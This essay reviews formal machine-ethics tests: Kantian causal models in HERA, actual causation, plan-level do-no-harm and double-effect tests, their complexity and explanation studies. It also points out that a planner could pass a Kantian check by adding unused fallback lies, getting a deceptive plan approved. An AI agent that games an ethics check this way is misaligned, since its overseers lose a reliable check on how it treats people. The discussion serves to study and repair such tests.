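In other work, HERA's developers adopt a convention that excludes the new equation. Lindner and colleagues represent refraining as an action with no direct consequences, so it may let harm happen but never directly causes it. Lindner and Möllney state the convention as a rule that the refraining action never appears in a model's equations. They use it to express the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen, which many moral philosophers accept. The drowning model in the Kantian paper fits this rule, though the paper doesn't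 state it.

The convention works only after someone has decided which action counts as refraining. Suppose a self-driving car with a pedestrian ahead can brake or drive on. If we write *hit* := *pedestrian* ∧ ¬*brake*, driving on does not cause the collision. If we write *hit* := *pedestrian* ∧ *driveOn*, it does, and Reading 2 prohibits driving on unless one of the car's goals benefits the pedestrian. Most people would choose the second equation, because they would not call driving into someone an omission. It is harder to decide whether a ship that keeps its course past a swimmer in distress is acting or refraining.

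With more than two options, the choice becomes more consequential. If Bob can also hand out ice creams, an equation that names the actions that leave Alice to drown would be

*drown* := *accident* ∧ (*refrain* ∨ *giveIceCream*).

Handing out ice creams now causes Alice's death, so Reading 2 prohibits it and only the rescue remains. This corrects the meritorious principle's absurd recommendation, but it also treats everything Bob might do instead of rescuing Alice as a way of drowning her.

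### Wasted talents and taxi fares

The model cannot reproduce Kant's verdict on one of his examples, as Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to develop his talent. In the model, enjoying life and making art are both goals that benefit Bob, so both actions treat him as an end and pass the test. The meritorious principle cannot distinguish the actions either, because each has goals that benefit one person.

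A modeller could give art the higher count by adding an audience that would enjoy Bob's paintings. Lindner and Bentzen reject this because it would reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kant describes the duty as one that Bob owes to himself. He says that laziness is compatible with preserving humanity but does not advance it. Lindner and Bentzen do not know what advancing humanity would consist of beyond people feeling happy, and they leave the case unsolved.

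In other cases the test is too strict. If you take a taxi, the driver is a means, because his work affects him and gets you to your destination. The test therefore requires you to have a goal that benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the passenger's goals must include the driver's earnings. You also need such a goal when you defend yourself against a murderer, since the blow that stops him also affects him. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of the goal that he not go to jail.

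These requirements are strange. Passengers usually pay without caring whether the driver prospers, and most people would say the driver's agreement to the trip is enough. Someone fighting off a murderer may reasonably want him in prison. If an office robot asks a cleaner to press a lift button and K includes the few seconds she loses, the robot's trip fails the test unless the robot also has some goal that is good for her. Reading 1 alone gives this verdict, because pressing the button is a means to the delivery.

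### What the HERA software returns

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is built around a model checker, a program that determines whether a logical formula is true in a given model. It expresses each ethical principle as one or more formulas. When Lindner and colleagues presented HERA in 2017, it covered utilitarianism, the doctrine of double effect, a do-no-harm principle and a principle based on Pareto dominance, which forbids an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none. They wanted a robot to have several principles so that it could hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflicted.

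Those early models assigned a number to how good or bad each outcome was but didn't list the people affected. Lindner and colleagues called this a limitation, because a principle's verdict couldn't depend on whether a person who was harmed also received a compensating benefit. The Kantian models added the list P and the affect relation.

Lindner and Bentzen demonstrate the software on the suicide case. The user loads the model with *suicide* set to true and runs three queries. The program returns True for whether Bob is a means under Reading 1 and False for whether he is an end. It also returns False for the principle as a whole, which means that the action is impermissible.

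The final query covers only the people in P. In the longer version of the paper, the false promise example has entries in K for both Alice and Bob, but P lists only Alice. In the conference version, P lists both. The difference doesn't change the result, because Bob passes anyway. If the modeller had left out Alice instead, the false promise would have been permissible under the definition, even though both of her minuses would still be in K.

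A user who sees only the verdict False cannot tell what went wrong, so Lindner and Möllney extended HERA to extract reasons for its verdicts. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a *necessary reason* is a fact without which the verdict would have been different. They demonstrate the method on a trolley problem with one person on each track. Under the do-no-harm principle, the software can report that pulling the lever is impermissible because the death of the person on the side track is bad and pulling the lever causes it.

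The Kantian formula has a similar form, so the method should carry over. In the flowers example, the sufficient reason would be that Bob's action treats Alice as a means and not as an end. If an action used two people merely as means, the facts about either of them would be a sufficient reason, and correcting the treatment of only one would not make the action permissible. Lindner and Möllney found the same pattern for a lever that kills two people, where no necessary reason is part of any sufficient reason.

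They also report that the method is too slow for real-time use. Explaining why refraining is permissible is very fast under the do-no-harm principle, but explanations under the doctrine of double effect take several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for this small trolley case. The delay comes from finding the reasons, because the number of candidate reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

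HERA has since been used in teaching. *Machine Ethics*, a set of course slides from the University of Edinburgh, works through the flowers example and then has students write the suicide and false promise models themselves. The slides link to a GitHub repository with one version in Python and another in Prolog, a logic programming language. The packaged Python version is older, and its last release on PyPI, the public index of Python software, was in October 2019.

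## When the causal condition misses people who were used

Under Reading 1, a person is a means only if what affected them was a but-for cause of one of the action's goals. An agent can deliberately exploit someone without meeting this condition. Suppose an AI agent has to get a travel form signed for its user. It emails a clerk, Ann, and tells her falsely that her manager has approved the trip:

*annBelieves* := *lie*
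*annSigns* := *annBelieves* ∧ ¬*annRefuses*
*formSigned* := *annSigns*

The background fact *annRefuses* is true if Ann turns the form down for an unrelated reason, such as a missed deadline. The goal is *formSigned*. K marks *annBelieves* with a minus for Ann, because she now believes something false. The example is not Lindner and Bentzen's, but the verdicts on it follow from their definitions as printed.

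If Ann signs, the test works as intended. The lie causes her false belief, the form would have stayed unsigned without that belief, and the goal does not benefit her. She is a means and not an end, so the lie is impermissible under both readings.

### A clerk who refuses

Now suppose the deadline has passed. Ann believes the story but refuses to sign. A but-for cause needs an effect that occurred, and since nobody signed the form, nothing caused its signing. Under Reading 1, Ann is therefore not a means and the lie is permissible. Any other action that achieves none of its goals is also permissible, whatever it does to people.

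If using a person means intentionally doing something to them in order to reach an end, the agent used Ann in both cases. One could object that it did not use her in the case where it got nothing out of her, but it told her the same lie for the same purpose, and the difference came from a deadline it may not have known about. Similarly, Kant would probably not have excused the lying borrower if the lender had turned out to have no money.

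How much this matters depends on when the test runs. A planner proposes a plan only if its model predicts that the plan will reach the goal. If we check the plan before the agent acts, *annRefuses* is false in the model, Ann signs, and the test blocks the lie. If we audit the plan afterward and enter that Ann actually refused, the test clears the same lie.

Reading 2 has no condition about goals, so it prohibits the lie even if Ann refuses. But it does so only because K has an entry for her false belief. If Ann sees through the story at once, *annBelieves* is false, and Reading 2 also permits the lie unless K assigns a minus for her to *lie* itself.

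### Two clerks when one would do

Suppose the agent sends the same email to Ann and to a second clerk, Ben. Either signature is enough, and both clerks sign:

*annBelieves* := *lie*
*benBelieves* := *lie*
*annSigns* := *annBelieves*
*benSigns* := *benBelieves*
*formSigned* := *annSigns* ∨ *benSigns*

The symbol ∨ means "or". K has a minus for each clerk's false belief. If we force *annBelieves* to be false, Ben still signs, and if we force *benBelieves* to be false, Ann still signs. Neither belief is a but-for cause of the goal, so under Reading 1 neither clerk is a means and the email is permissible.

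Reading 1 prohibits lying to one clerk but permits lying to two if both sign. If the agent emails a hundred clerks and at least two sign, Reading 1 implies that it used none of them. Checking the plan in advance doesn't help, because the model already predicts the extra signatures. Reading 2 prohibits the email, since none of the clerks would have believed the story without it.

### A second clerk in reserve

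A more economical agent writes to Ann first and sends Ben the same story only if Ann does not sign:

*annBelieves* := *lie*
*annSigns* := *annBelieves* ∧ ¬*annRefuses*
*benBelieves* := *lie* ∧ ¬*annSigns*
*benSigns* := *benBelieves*
*formSigned* := *annSigns* ∨ *benSigns*

The action *lie* now stands for the whole procedure, including the fallback. Ann signs, and the agent never contacts Ben. But if we force *annBelieves* to be false, the agent turns to Ben, who signs instead, and the goal is still reached. Ann's belief is therefore not a but-for cause of the goal, so Reading 1 permits the procedure, although she is the only person the agent deceived and the only one who signed.

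Philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that one cause brings about an effect that another would otherwise have brought about. Lindner and Bentzen concede that their definition "does not cope with cases of preemption". In their example, an agent shoots someone who is already about to die of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, because the victim would have died without it. They do not pursue the problem, since none of their examples involves it.

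This is a serious problem for planners, because reliable plans have fallbacks. Adding an unused fallback to a plan can never create a new but-for cause of the goal. If cancelling an event defeats the goal even with the fallback, cancelling it would also have defeated the goal without the fallback. But a fallback can stop an existing cause from counting, as Ben does for Ann. Under Reading 1, a planner with more fallbacks therefore passes more often while doing the same things to people. A planner that searched for plans the test permits could get its lie to Ann approved by arranging to lie to Ben if necessary.

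Reading 2 still prohibits the procedure, because the lie is a but-for cause of Ann's belief. However, it also relies on but-for causes, so it has a smaller version of the same gap. If K records only the poisoned man's death and not the shot, he is not a means under either reading. The same happens if a colleague has already convinced Ann that her manager approved the trip, or if two actions in one plan produce the same fact.

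A modeller could try to fix Reading 1 by giving Ann a minus for *lie* instead of for *annBelieves*. Nobody would have signed without the lie, so *lie* is a but-for cause of the goal, and Ann counts as a means whether Ben receives the same email or waits in reserve. This fix fails if the office passes unsigned forms to Ben and he would have signed without being told anything, because then the lie is not a but-for cause either. The fix also erases the distinction Reading 1 was meant to draw. If we give the man on the side track a minus for *pull* instead of for his death, he becomes a means to saving the five, because pulling the lever saves them.

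### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

A better repair is to replace the but-for test with a definition of cause that can handle spare causes. Halpern and Pearl have published several versions of such a definition. The simplest comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A fact or set of facts X is an *actual cause* of an outcome φ if and only if:

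1. X and φ both actually occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that φ fails if we change X while holding every variable in W at its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where u is the situation, x′ gives the changed values of X, and w gives the values that the variables in W actually had. W can be empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Earlier versions allowed W to take values it did not actually have, which led to some odd verdicts. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition made A's loading of the gun a cause of the death, because it allowed us to imagine that B had fired and C had not.

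With Ben in reserve, we change *annBelieves* to false and hold *benBelieves* at its actual value, which is also false:

| | What happened | Ann does not believe | Ann does not believe, *benBelieves* held |
|---|---|---|---|
| *annBelieves* | true | false | false |
| *annSigns* | true | false | false |
| *benBelieves* | false | true | false |
| *benSigns* | false | true | false |
| *formSigned* | true | true | false |

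The but-for test compares the first two columns, which have the same last row. Halpern's definition also allows a comparison with the third column, where the form stays unsigned. Ann's belief is therefore an actual cause of the signature, while Ben never had the belief, so it isn't a cause in his case. If Reading 1 uses actual causes instead of but-for causes, Ann is a means, Ben is not, and the procedure is impermissible.

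When both clerks receive the email, holding variables fixed does not help in the same way. Ben actually believed the story and signed, so holding either fact fixed keeps the form signed whatever Ann does. Her belief alone is therefore not an actual cause, and neither is his. The two beliefs together are an actual cause, because the form would go unsigned if neither clerk believed the story but would still be signed if either one did. Halpern calls each member of such a set *part of a cause*. Both clerks would count as means under Reading 1 only if its causal condition covered parts of causes as well as whole causes.

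That makes the condition broader. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee after an assassin has decided not to poison it. The antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause of the victim's survival, so the antidote is part of a cause, even though it is not a cause by itself. Similarly, if our agent also lies to a receptionist who would have let the form through anyway, the receptionist counts as a means. I think most people who object to the lie to Ann would accept that result, since the agent deceived the receptionist for the same purpose.

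### What the repair costs

A but-for check takes one intervention and one pass through the equations, but to check an actual cause, a program may have to try many sets of variables to hold fixed. With twenty other variables, there are about a million such sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is an actual cause is NP-complete, so a proposed set can be verified quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a cause made of several facts, the program must also rule out every smaller cause. Both problems are easier than under earlier versions of the definition, and neither is hard to solve for a model as small as the clerks'.

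The verdict also becomes more sensitive to how someone writes the model. Take the email to both clerks and add one variable, which is true when Ben's signature is the only one:

*onlyBen* := *benSigns* ∧ ¬*annSigns*
*formSigned* := *annSigns* ∨ *onlyBen*

The form is signed in the same situations as before. But *onlyBen* is actually false, and if we hold it false, the form is not signed if Ann doesn't believe the story. Her belief is now an actual cause by itself, and Ben's is not part of any actual cause. The verdict therefore no longer covers him, although the agent told him the same lie and he signed the same form.

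This adapts Halpern's change to a forest fire example with two sufficient causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. He considers the result an advantage because the added variable shows which details of the fire the modeller cares about. That is reasonable for explaining fires, but in a test for using people, adding a variable lets the modeller choose which of two deceived clerks counts. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, call this dependence on the model the most severe problem with Halpern and Pearl's approach.

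Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to holding variables fixed because it can produce states that violate the model's equations. The last column of the table shows such a state, in which Ann has not signed but the agent does not turn to Ben. They also reject the but-for test, and name Lindner and Bentzen among those who rely on it. They instead use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, by which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Ann's belief and her willingness to sign were together sufficient for a signature, but her willingness alone was not. Her belief is therefore a cause whether Ben also signs or waits in reserve. If he also signs, his belief is a cause for the same reason, so the test does not need the notion of parts of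 causes.

### Causes in the history of a plan

Sarmiento and colleagues apply the NESS test to an action language, a formal language for describing how actions change the world, and prove that their program correctly computes the causes the test defines. Such languages suit planners because they record the order of events. Liu and Belle use another, the situation calculus, which represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it.

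In a history of this kind, an unused fallback causes no problem. If the agent lied to Ann, she signed, and the agent stopped, the history contains no message to Ben, so removing the lie to Ann leaves nothing that would get the form signed. The difficulty returns only if the agent lies to both clerks, one after the other.

Recent definitions give different results for that history. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on the idea that the primary cause is the action that made the outcome true, provided no later action undid it. If each clerk signs as soon as the lie arrives, the lie to Ann is the primary cause and the lie to Ben is not, because the form already had Ann's signature when Ben signed. The paper proves that its definition agrees with a modified but-for test, which removes the cause and the actions it pre-empted from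 the history. A Kantian test that used this definition would leave Ben out, although the agent deceived him to get the same form signed.

Under Liu and Belle's definition, the two lies together are the cause. They define a cause as the shortest opening stretch of the history whose removal would leave the goal unachieved, after also deleting any later actions that have become impossible. The goal must hold from the end of that stretch onwards. If a program can look up what holds after any sequence of actions, the time needed to find the cause grows only slightly faster than the length of the history. But a cause has to start at the beginning of the history, so it can include irrelevant actions. If the agent reminded a third clerk, Carla, about a meeting before it lied to Ann, the reminder would be part of the cause of the signature. A Kantian test that counted everyone affected by such a cause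 would classify Carla as a means to getting the form signed, even though she had nothing to do with it.

None of these definitions applies to the lie that Ann refused, because they all cover only outcomes that occurred. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) comes closest, since it allows actions with uncertain results. An action *possibly causes* an outcome if it is a cause in at least one of the runs where the outcome occurs, and *certainly causes* it if it is a cause in all of them. In the paper's example, a robot crosses two risky places and may become vulnerable at either. The first move certainly causes the vulnerability, because the robot either became vulnerable there or needed that move to reach the second place, while the second move only possibly causes it.

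Before the agent sends its email, the lie possibly causes the signature, even if Ann will probably refuse, so a planner could reject the lie without predicting that it would work. After she refuses, the definition no longer helps, because it applies only to runs in which the outcome occurred. An auditor would do better to run the test on the situation the agent expected when it sent the email. This fits Lindner and Bentzen's view that the model represents what the agent considers possible, but it requires a record of what the agent predicted.

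## Testing a whole plan

The Kantian test judges a single action, but a planning agent produces a sequence, and judging its actions one at a time can give wrong answers. Suppose the office robot parks in front of a fire exit while it waits for the lift and then drives away. Parking there is bad on its own, but the finished plan leaves the exit clear. Now suppose the robot leaves two parcels in front of the exit, each big enough to block it. Cancelling either delivery alone would leave the exit blocked, so neither is a but-for cause of the blockage, although the plan as a whole caused it.

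*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), which was followed by a journal version in 2020, adapts several ethical principles to whole plans. It gives the example of utilitarianism, which tells agents to bring about the best outcome they can. Applied to each action separately, utilitarianism would forbid any temporary loss, even one the plan needs to do much more good later.

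### States, actions and outside events

A planning task in this formalism has four parts: state variables, actions, an initial state and a goal condition. A variable can have more than two values. For example, a trolley's position can be the start, the left track or the right track. A *fact* is a variable paired with a value, such as *man = dead*. Each action has preconditions and effects, and an effect can depend on the state in which the agent acts.

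The model also contains *outside events*, which happen at fixed times without any action by the agent, provided their preconditions hold. The program checks the final state only after the agent's last action and any later outside events.

For moral judgments, the modeller gives a utility to every fact and to each of the agent's actions. A negative utility means the fact or action is bad. A state's utility is the sum of its facts' utilities. An action's own utility doesn't have to match the utility of its effects, because some moral theories hold that certain actions are wrong whatever they lead to.

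In the lever story, the agent has one action, *pull*, which moves the lever from right to left. The trolley's movement is an outside event at times 1 and 2. At time 1, the trolley takes whichever track the lever points to. At time 2, it kills the one man if it is on the left track and the five men if it is on the right. The goal is *men = alive*. The five are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, the one man is worth 1 alive and −1 dead, and everything else is worth 0.

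In the footbridge story, the only action is *push*, which changes *man* from *onBridge* to *deadOnTrack*. The trolley arrives at time 1 and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The utilities are the same as before, except that pushing itself has a utility of −1.

### Harms that the agent could have skipped

A plan fails the *do-no-harm test* if skipping some of its actions would have avoided a bad fact in its final state. The program tries every combination of actions to skip, so the plan of the robot with two parcels fails, because skipping both deliveries leaves the exit clear. When skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too and continues.

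Both trolley plans fail this test, because the one man would have lived if the agent had not acted. Doing nothing passes, since there is nothing to skip. (Strictly speaking, doing nothing isn't a plan here, because the five die and the goal is for them to live, but Lindner and colleagues judge it anyway.)

The test can fail a plan even if the world ends up exactly as it started. Suppose an exit is blocked when the robot arrives, and the robot clears it and later blocks it again. If the robot had skipped only the second action, the exit would have stayed clear, so the plan fails. By contrast, Lindner and colleagues report that a do-no-harm rule proposed by Weld and Etzioni in 1994 accepts any final harm that was present at the start.

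The *Asimovian test*, named after science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, is stricter. A plan fails if any other available plan would have avoided one of its final harms. In both trolley stories, the test forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each leaves somebody dead whom the other would have saved.

### Finding the means by deleting effects

Lindner and colleagues separate means from side effects by deleting effects instead of skipping actions. A fact *f* is a means to a goal fact *g* if *g* holds at the end of the plan, and deleting the effect *f* from some subset of the plan's actions, while leaving the rest of each action in place, makes *g* false at the end.

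An example shows why the definition has to consider subsets. An agent switches on an electric light and also lights a candle to make an object visible. Each action has the effect of lighting the room. If we delete that effect from only one of them, the object is still visible, so we have to delete it from both.

Deleting the effect from every action that has it is not always enough, as the other example shows. An agent presses a toggle switch twice, and each press makes an outside event flip the light. The light ends up the same after two presses as after none, so deleting both makes no difference, but deleting only one changes the light's final state. The definition therefore has to allow deleting the effect from any subset of the actions that have it, from a single action to all of them.

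This covers cases where several actions produce the same fact, but not the case of the two clerks who were told the same lie, because Ann's false belief and Ben's false belief are different facts.

A plan fails the *instrumental-harm test* if some bad fact in its final state is a means to its goal. Pushing the man fails because, if we delete *deadOnTrack* from the effects of the push, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five. Pulling the lever passes because deleting the man's death would not put the five back in danger.

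A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail the instrumental-harm test, even though the latter is meant to be more tolerant. Lindner and colleagues give an abstract counterexample, and a small change to the footbridge case gives a more concrete one. Suppose the bridge is going to collapse at time 2 and kill the man anyway. Skipping the push no longer saves him, so the push passes the do-no-harm test. But he still has to be on the track at time 1 to stop the trolley, so his death is a means and the push fails the instrumental-harm test, which is the better verdict if we care about how an agent uses people.

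The *double-effect test* combines this condition with four others. A plan passes if all of the following hold:

1. None of its actions is bad in itself.
2. At least one of its goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
4. It passes the instrumental-harm test.
5. The utility of its final state is greater than zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five, with a final utility of 5 − 1 = 4. The push has the same final utility but violates conditions 1 and 4. The tests give these verdicts on the two stories:

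| Test | A plan fails if | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | one of its actions is bad in itself | passes | fails |
| Utilitarian | the agent could have reached a better state | passes | passes |
| Do-no-harm | skipping some of its actions would avoid a final harm | fails | fails |
| Asimovian | some other plan would avoid a final harm | fails | fails |
| Instrumental-harm | a final harm is a means to its goal | passes | fails |
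| Double-effect | it violates any of the five conditions | passes | fails |

Condition 5 is a weak safeguard because it adds up every fact in the final state, including those the plan did not affect. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills ten as a side effect, with each person worth 1 alive and −1 dead. The total is −9, so the plan fails. If the modeller also lists twenty people who are safe at home, the total is 11 and the plan passes. This weakness follows from the definition, although Lindner and colleagues don't discuss it.

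### When an outside event does the harm

Under the 2019 definition of a means, we may delete effects only from the plan's own actions. In the lever case, the trolley kills the man, so *pull* has no effect *man = dead* to delete. The plan would therefore pass whether or not his death helped anyone.

Thomson's looped track shows the difference. We add an outside event at time 3, in which the trolley comes round the loop and kills the five if it is on the left track and the man there is still alive. The five now survive only because the trolley hits him. The instrumental-harm test still permits pulling the lever, because his death is still an effect of the trolley's movement, and under this definition a harm that only outside events bring about can never be a means.

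This is a serious gap for third parties, because an outside event is the natural way to model how other people react. Suppose an AI agent adds a false approval to an office's records. Ann reads and believes it, then signs the form. Her false belief is bad for her and the goal depends on it, but the plan passes because reading the record is not one of the agent's actions. The plan would have failed if the modeller had instead written her belief as a direct effect of adding the approval.

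The obvious repair is to allow deletions from outside events too. The looped lever and the false approval would then fail the test. The ordinary lever would still pass, now for the right reason, which is that the five survive even if the trolley does not kill the man on the side track.

### The problem of closeness

The instrumental-harm test also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the facts. *deadOnTrack* combines the man's position, which stops the trolley, with his death, which is the harm. We can use two variables instead:

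*push*: *place* := *track*, *life* := *dead*

The trolley kills the five if *place = bridge*. As before, the man's death has a utility of −1, and we give his being on the track a utility of 0.

If we delete *life := dead* from the push, the man lands on the track alive, the trolley stops and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means. If we delete *place := track*, the five die, so his being on the track is a means, but it isn't bad in the model. The push therefore now passes the instrumental-harm test. It fails the double-effect test only because the modeller gave pushing itself a utility of −1, and it would pass if that utility were 0.

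Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. It is hard to explain why a harm so close to the agent's means should count as part of the means rather than as a side effect. In an early example, Foot's cavers claim they wanted only to blow the fat man into small pieces, not to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. A modeller could give *place = track* a negative utility, but standing on a railway track isn't much of a harm in itself. It is terrible because of the death that follows, which the model already counts separately.

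Reading 1 of the Kantian test works better here because what affects the man doesn't have to harm him. If the affect relation lists his being on the track, with either a plus or a minus, he is a means, and since no goal benefits him, the push is impermissible. If the relation lists only his death, Reading 1 permits the push too.

The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a similar change to the doctrine of double effect in 1989. His version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, applies when an agent deliberately involves victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed by it. The harm itself doesn't have to be useful. This covers the man on the footbridge however we divide the facts, but it also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others. Quinn can still permit the soldier's act, because he thinks such harms need a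 stronger justification, not that they are always wrong. Under Reading 1, by contrast, the soldier is a means because his body protects the others, so his sacrifice is impermissible unless one of his goals benefits him.

Closeness also undermines a remedy for temporary harms. The do-no-harm and instrumental-harm tests both check only for bad facts in the final state, so a plan to lock a guard in a cupboard, take his keys and let him out again would pass both. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact, such as *guardWasLockedIn*, that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true forever. This works for the do-no-harm test, because the agent could have avoided the new fact by not locking the guard in. It fails for the instrumental-harm test, because deleting *guardWasLockedIn* from the effects of locking him in still leaves the guard in the cupboard and the agent with the keys. The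 test therefore doesn't count the new fact as a means, even though the harm it records was one.

### How hard the tests are to compute

The deontological test is easy to compute. The program looks up the utility of each action, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

The do-no-harm test may have to try every combination of actions to skip, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. If a plan fails, a short proof consists of the harm and the actions to skip, and it can be checked quickly by rerunning the plan without those actions. As with Halpern's actual causes, though, no known method always finds such a proof quickly.

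To show that the problem really is this hard, they turn a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle, called 3SAT, gives a list of clauses, each with three statements about some true-or-false variables. We have to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause contains at least one true statement. The corresponding plan works as follows:

1. One action for each variable sets it to true. Skipping the action leaves it false.
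2. One action for each clause marks the clause as satisfied if one of its statements is true.
3. An action *G* achieves the goal and, if every clause is satisfied, sets a further variable *b* to true.
4. A final action *B* sets *b* to false, which is the only bad fact in the model.

*b* is false at the start, so to avoid the harm we have to skip *B* and also get *G* to set *b* to true. That is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to run the do-no-harm test would therefore be a fast way to solve 3SAT, which nobody has found. (In the printed proof, *G* sets *b* to false, but the argument only works if it sets *b* to true.)

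The instrumental-harm test is also co-NP-complete, by a similar argument that deletes effects instead of skipping actions. The double-effect test is co-NP-complete too, because its other four conditions are quick to check. For that proof, Lindner and colleagues give the goal a utility of 2, so that the total stays above zero despite the harm of −1.

The utilitarian and Asimovian tests compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which makes them PSPACE-complete. A program can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than co-NP-complete problems. The proofs show that running either test can be as hard as planning. For the utilitarian test, the proof adds two facts worth 1 each to an arbitrary planning problem. The agent can always achieve one of them in a single step,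 but can achieve the other only after solving the original problem. The one-step plan is therefore the best possible exactly when the original problem has no solution. For the Asimovian test, the proof defines the harm as the original goal not holding. If the goal doesn't hold at the start, doing nothing fails the test exactly when some plan could achieve the goal.

A planner that searches for permissible plans has to run such a test many times. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built the do-no-harm test into Fast Downward, an existing planning program. The planner extends the most promising partial plan first, and Benninger adds a penalty to a partial plan for each avoidable harm it has caused so far. The planner can't discard a harmful partial plan, because a later action might undo the harm. It stores the state that each selection of skipped actions leads to, so it doesn't have to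 rerun every selection from the beginning. The number of selections still doubles with every action added to the plan. The penalty can also make the planner return a suboptimal permissible plan.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, avoid the search by using a simpler notion of cause. They say a plan causes a bad fact if some action in the plan has that fact as an effect and the fact holds at the end. They can then add a marker to the model for each bad fact that an action produces and require that no marked fact holds at the end, so an ordinary planner will find only plans that meet this requirement. In models like theirs, without outside events or conditional effects, the simpler rule forbids every plan that the original do-no-harm test forbids, and some others. For example, if a stranger's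 parcel already blocks an exit, a robot that leaves another parcel there breaks the simpler rule, even though the exit would have stayed blocked without the delivery.

### Explaining a verdict to a user

That system's main purpose is to explain its verdicts. It extracts sufficient and necessary reasons, as Lindner and Möllney's extension of HERA does for single actions. The user can also ask why the robot chose one plan over another. Suppose a railway controller asks why the robot recommends leaving the lever alone rather than pulling it. The system searches for a plan that pulls the lever and passes the do-no-harm test. There isn't one, so it drops the test, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and explains that this plan is impermissible because pulling the lever causes the one person's death.

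Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations on 300 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on the footbridge case. Those who had read the utilitarian explanation were significantly more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man. Adding a comparison with the alternative action made no significant difference. The study is evidence that people can apply a simple principle from one trolley story to another, but it provides little evidence about longer plans or rules with several conditions. Krarup and colleagues expect that people may need an explanation of the rule itself when it has several conditions.

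### Utilities that belong to nobody

None of these tests can determine whether a plan uses a person. The model assigns utilities to facts but doesn't record whose good or harm they are. We can infer from the variable's name that *man = dead* is about the man on the side track, but the program can't. In the same model, *men* combines five people into one variable. If a plan takes something from one person, the program doesn't represent whether it goes to someone else or back to the same person. The instrumental-harm test therefore can't make an exception for an amputation that saves the patient's own life.

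None of the six tests detects use that does no harm. Bob's flowers make Alice happy, and he wants her to be happy only for Celia's sake. The instrumental-harm test doesn't count this against his plan, because Alice's happiness is a good fact. Likewise, the tests don't detect a robot's use of a cleaner to press a lift button unless the modeller gives her effort a negative utility.

No published work appears to apply the Kantian test to plans. None of the papers listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*, which covers 2016 to 2020, describes doing so in its title or abstract. The HERA project offers separate tutorials for Kantian models and for moral planning, according to the University of Edinburgh slides. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) may come closest to connecting effects with people. In its example, a care robot can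 either beg an elderly man, Frank, to exercise or lie to him. The example includes the positive effect of good health on Frank, but the paper's worked explanation relies only on the rule that lying is bad.

The two approaches would not be hard to combine on paper. We could add a list of people and an affect relation to the planning model, and count someone as a means if a fact that affects them is a means to the plan's goal. The definition of an end could stay as it is. The test would have to cover facts throughout the plan, because the cleaner has finished pressing the button long before the parcel arrives. It would also have to allow deletions from outside events. Otherwise, it would miss Bob's use of Alice whenever we model her happiness as her own reaction to the flowers rather than as something Bob does.

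### A double-effect layer for planners

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use formal logic to address the same problem. Their language has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They want to use it to build new agents or to add a layer that checks existing ones, including planners. An action passes if it isn't forbidden, its net utility exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one.

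The test for whether an effect is a means removes the things involved in the effect, not the effect itself. It deletes every statement in the model that mentions those things, then checks whether the goal still follows. This is very close to Thomson's proposal to imagine that the one person had gone out of existence, and it gives the same answers for the lever and footbridge cases. The program decides whether the death is a means in about half a second or less.

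This definition avoids the problem of closeness in the footbridge case. "On the track" and "dead" both mention the man, so removing him removes both, however the modeller divides the facts. The definition also covers the looped track, where the trolley kills him. But it is too broad when the same person is involved in the plan in two separate ways. Suppose the cleaner presses the lift button for the robot, and the robot later blocks her path for a minute. Without her, the robot would never have reached the fourth floor, so her delay counts as a means to the delivery, although the delay contributed nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a related difficulty with effects that involve the same object, and describe the definition as a first attempt.

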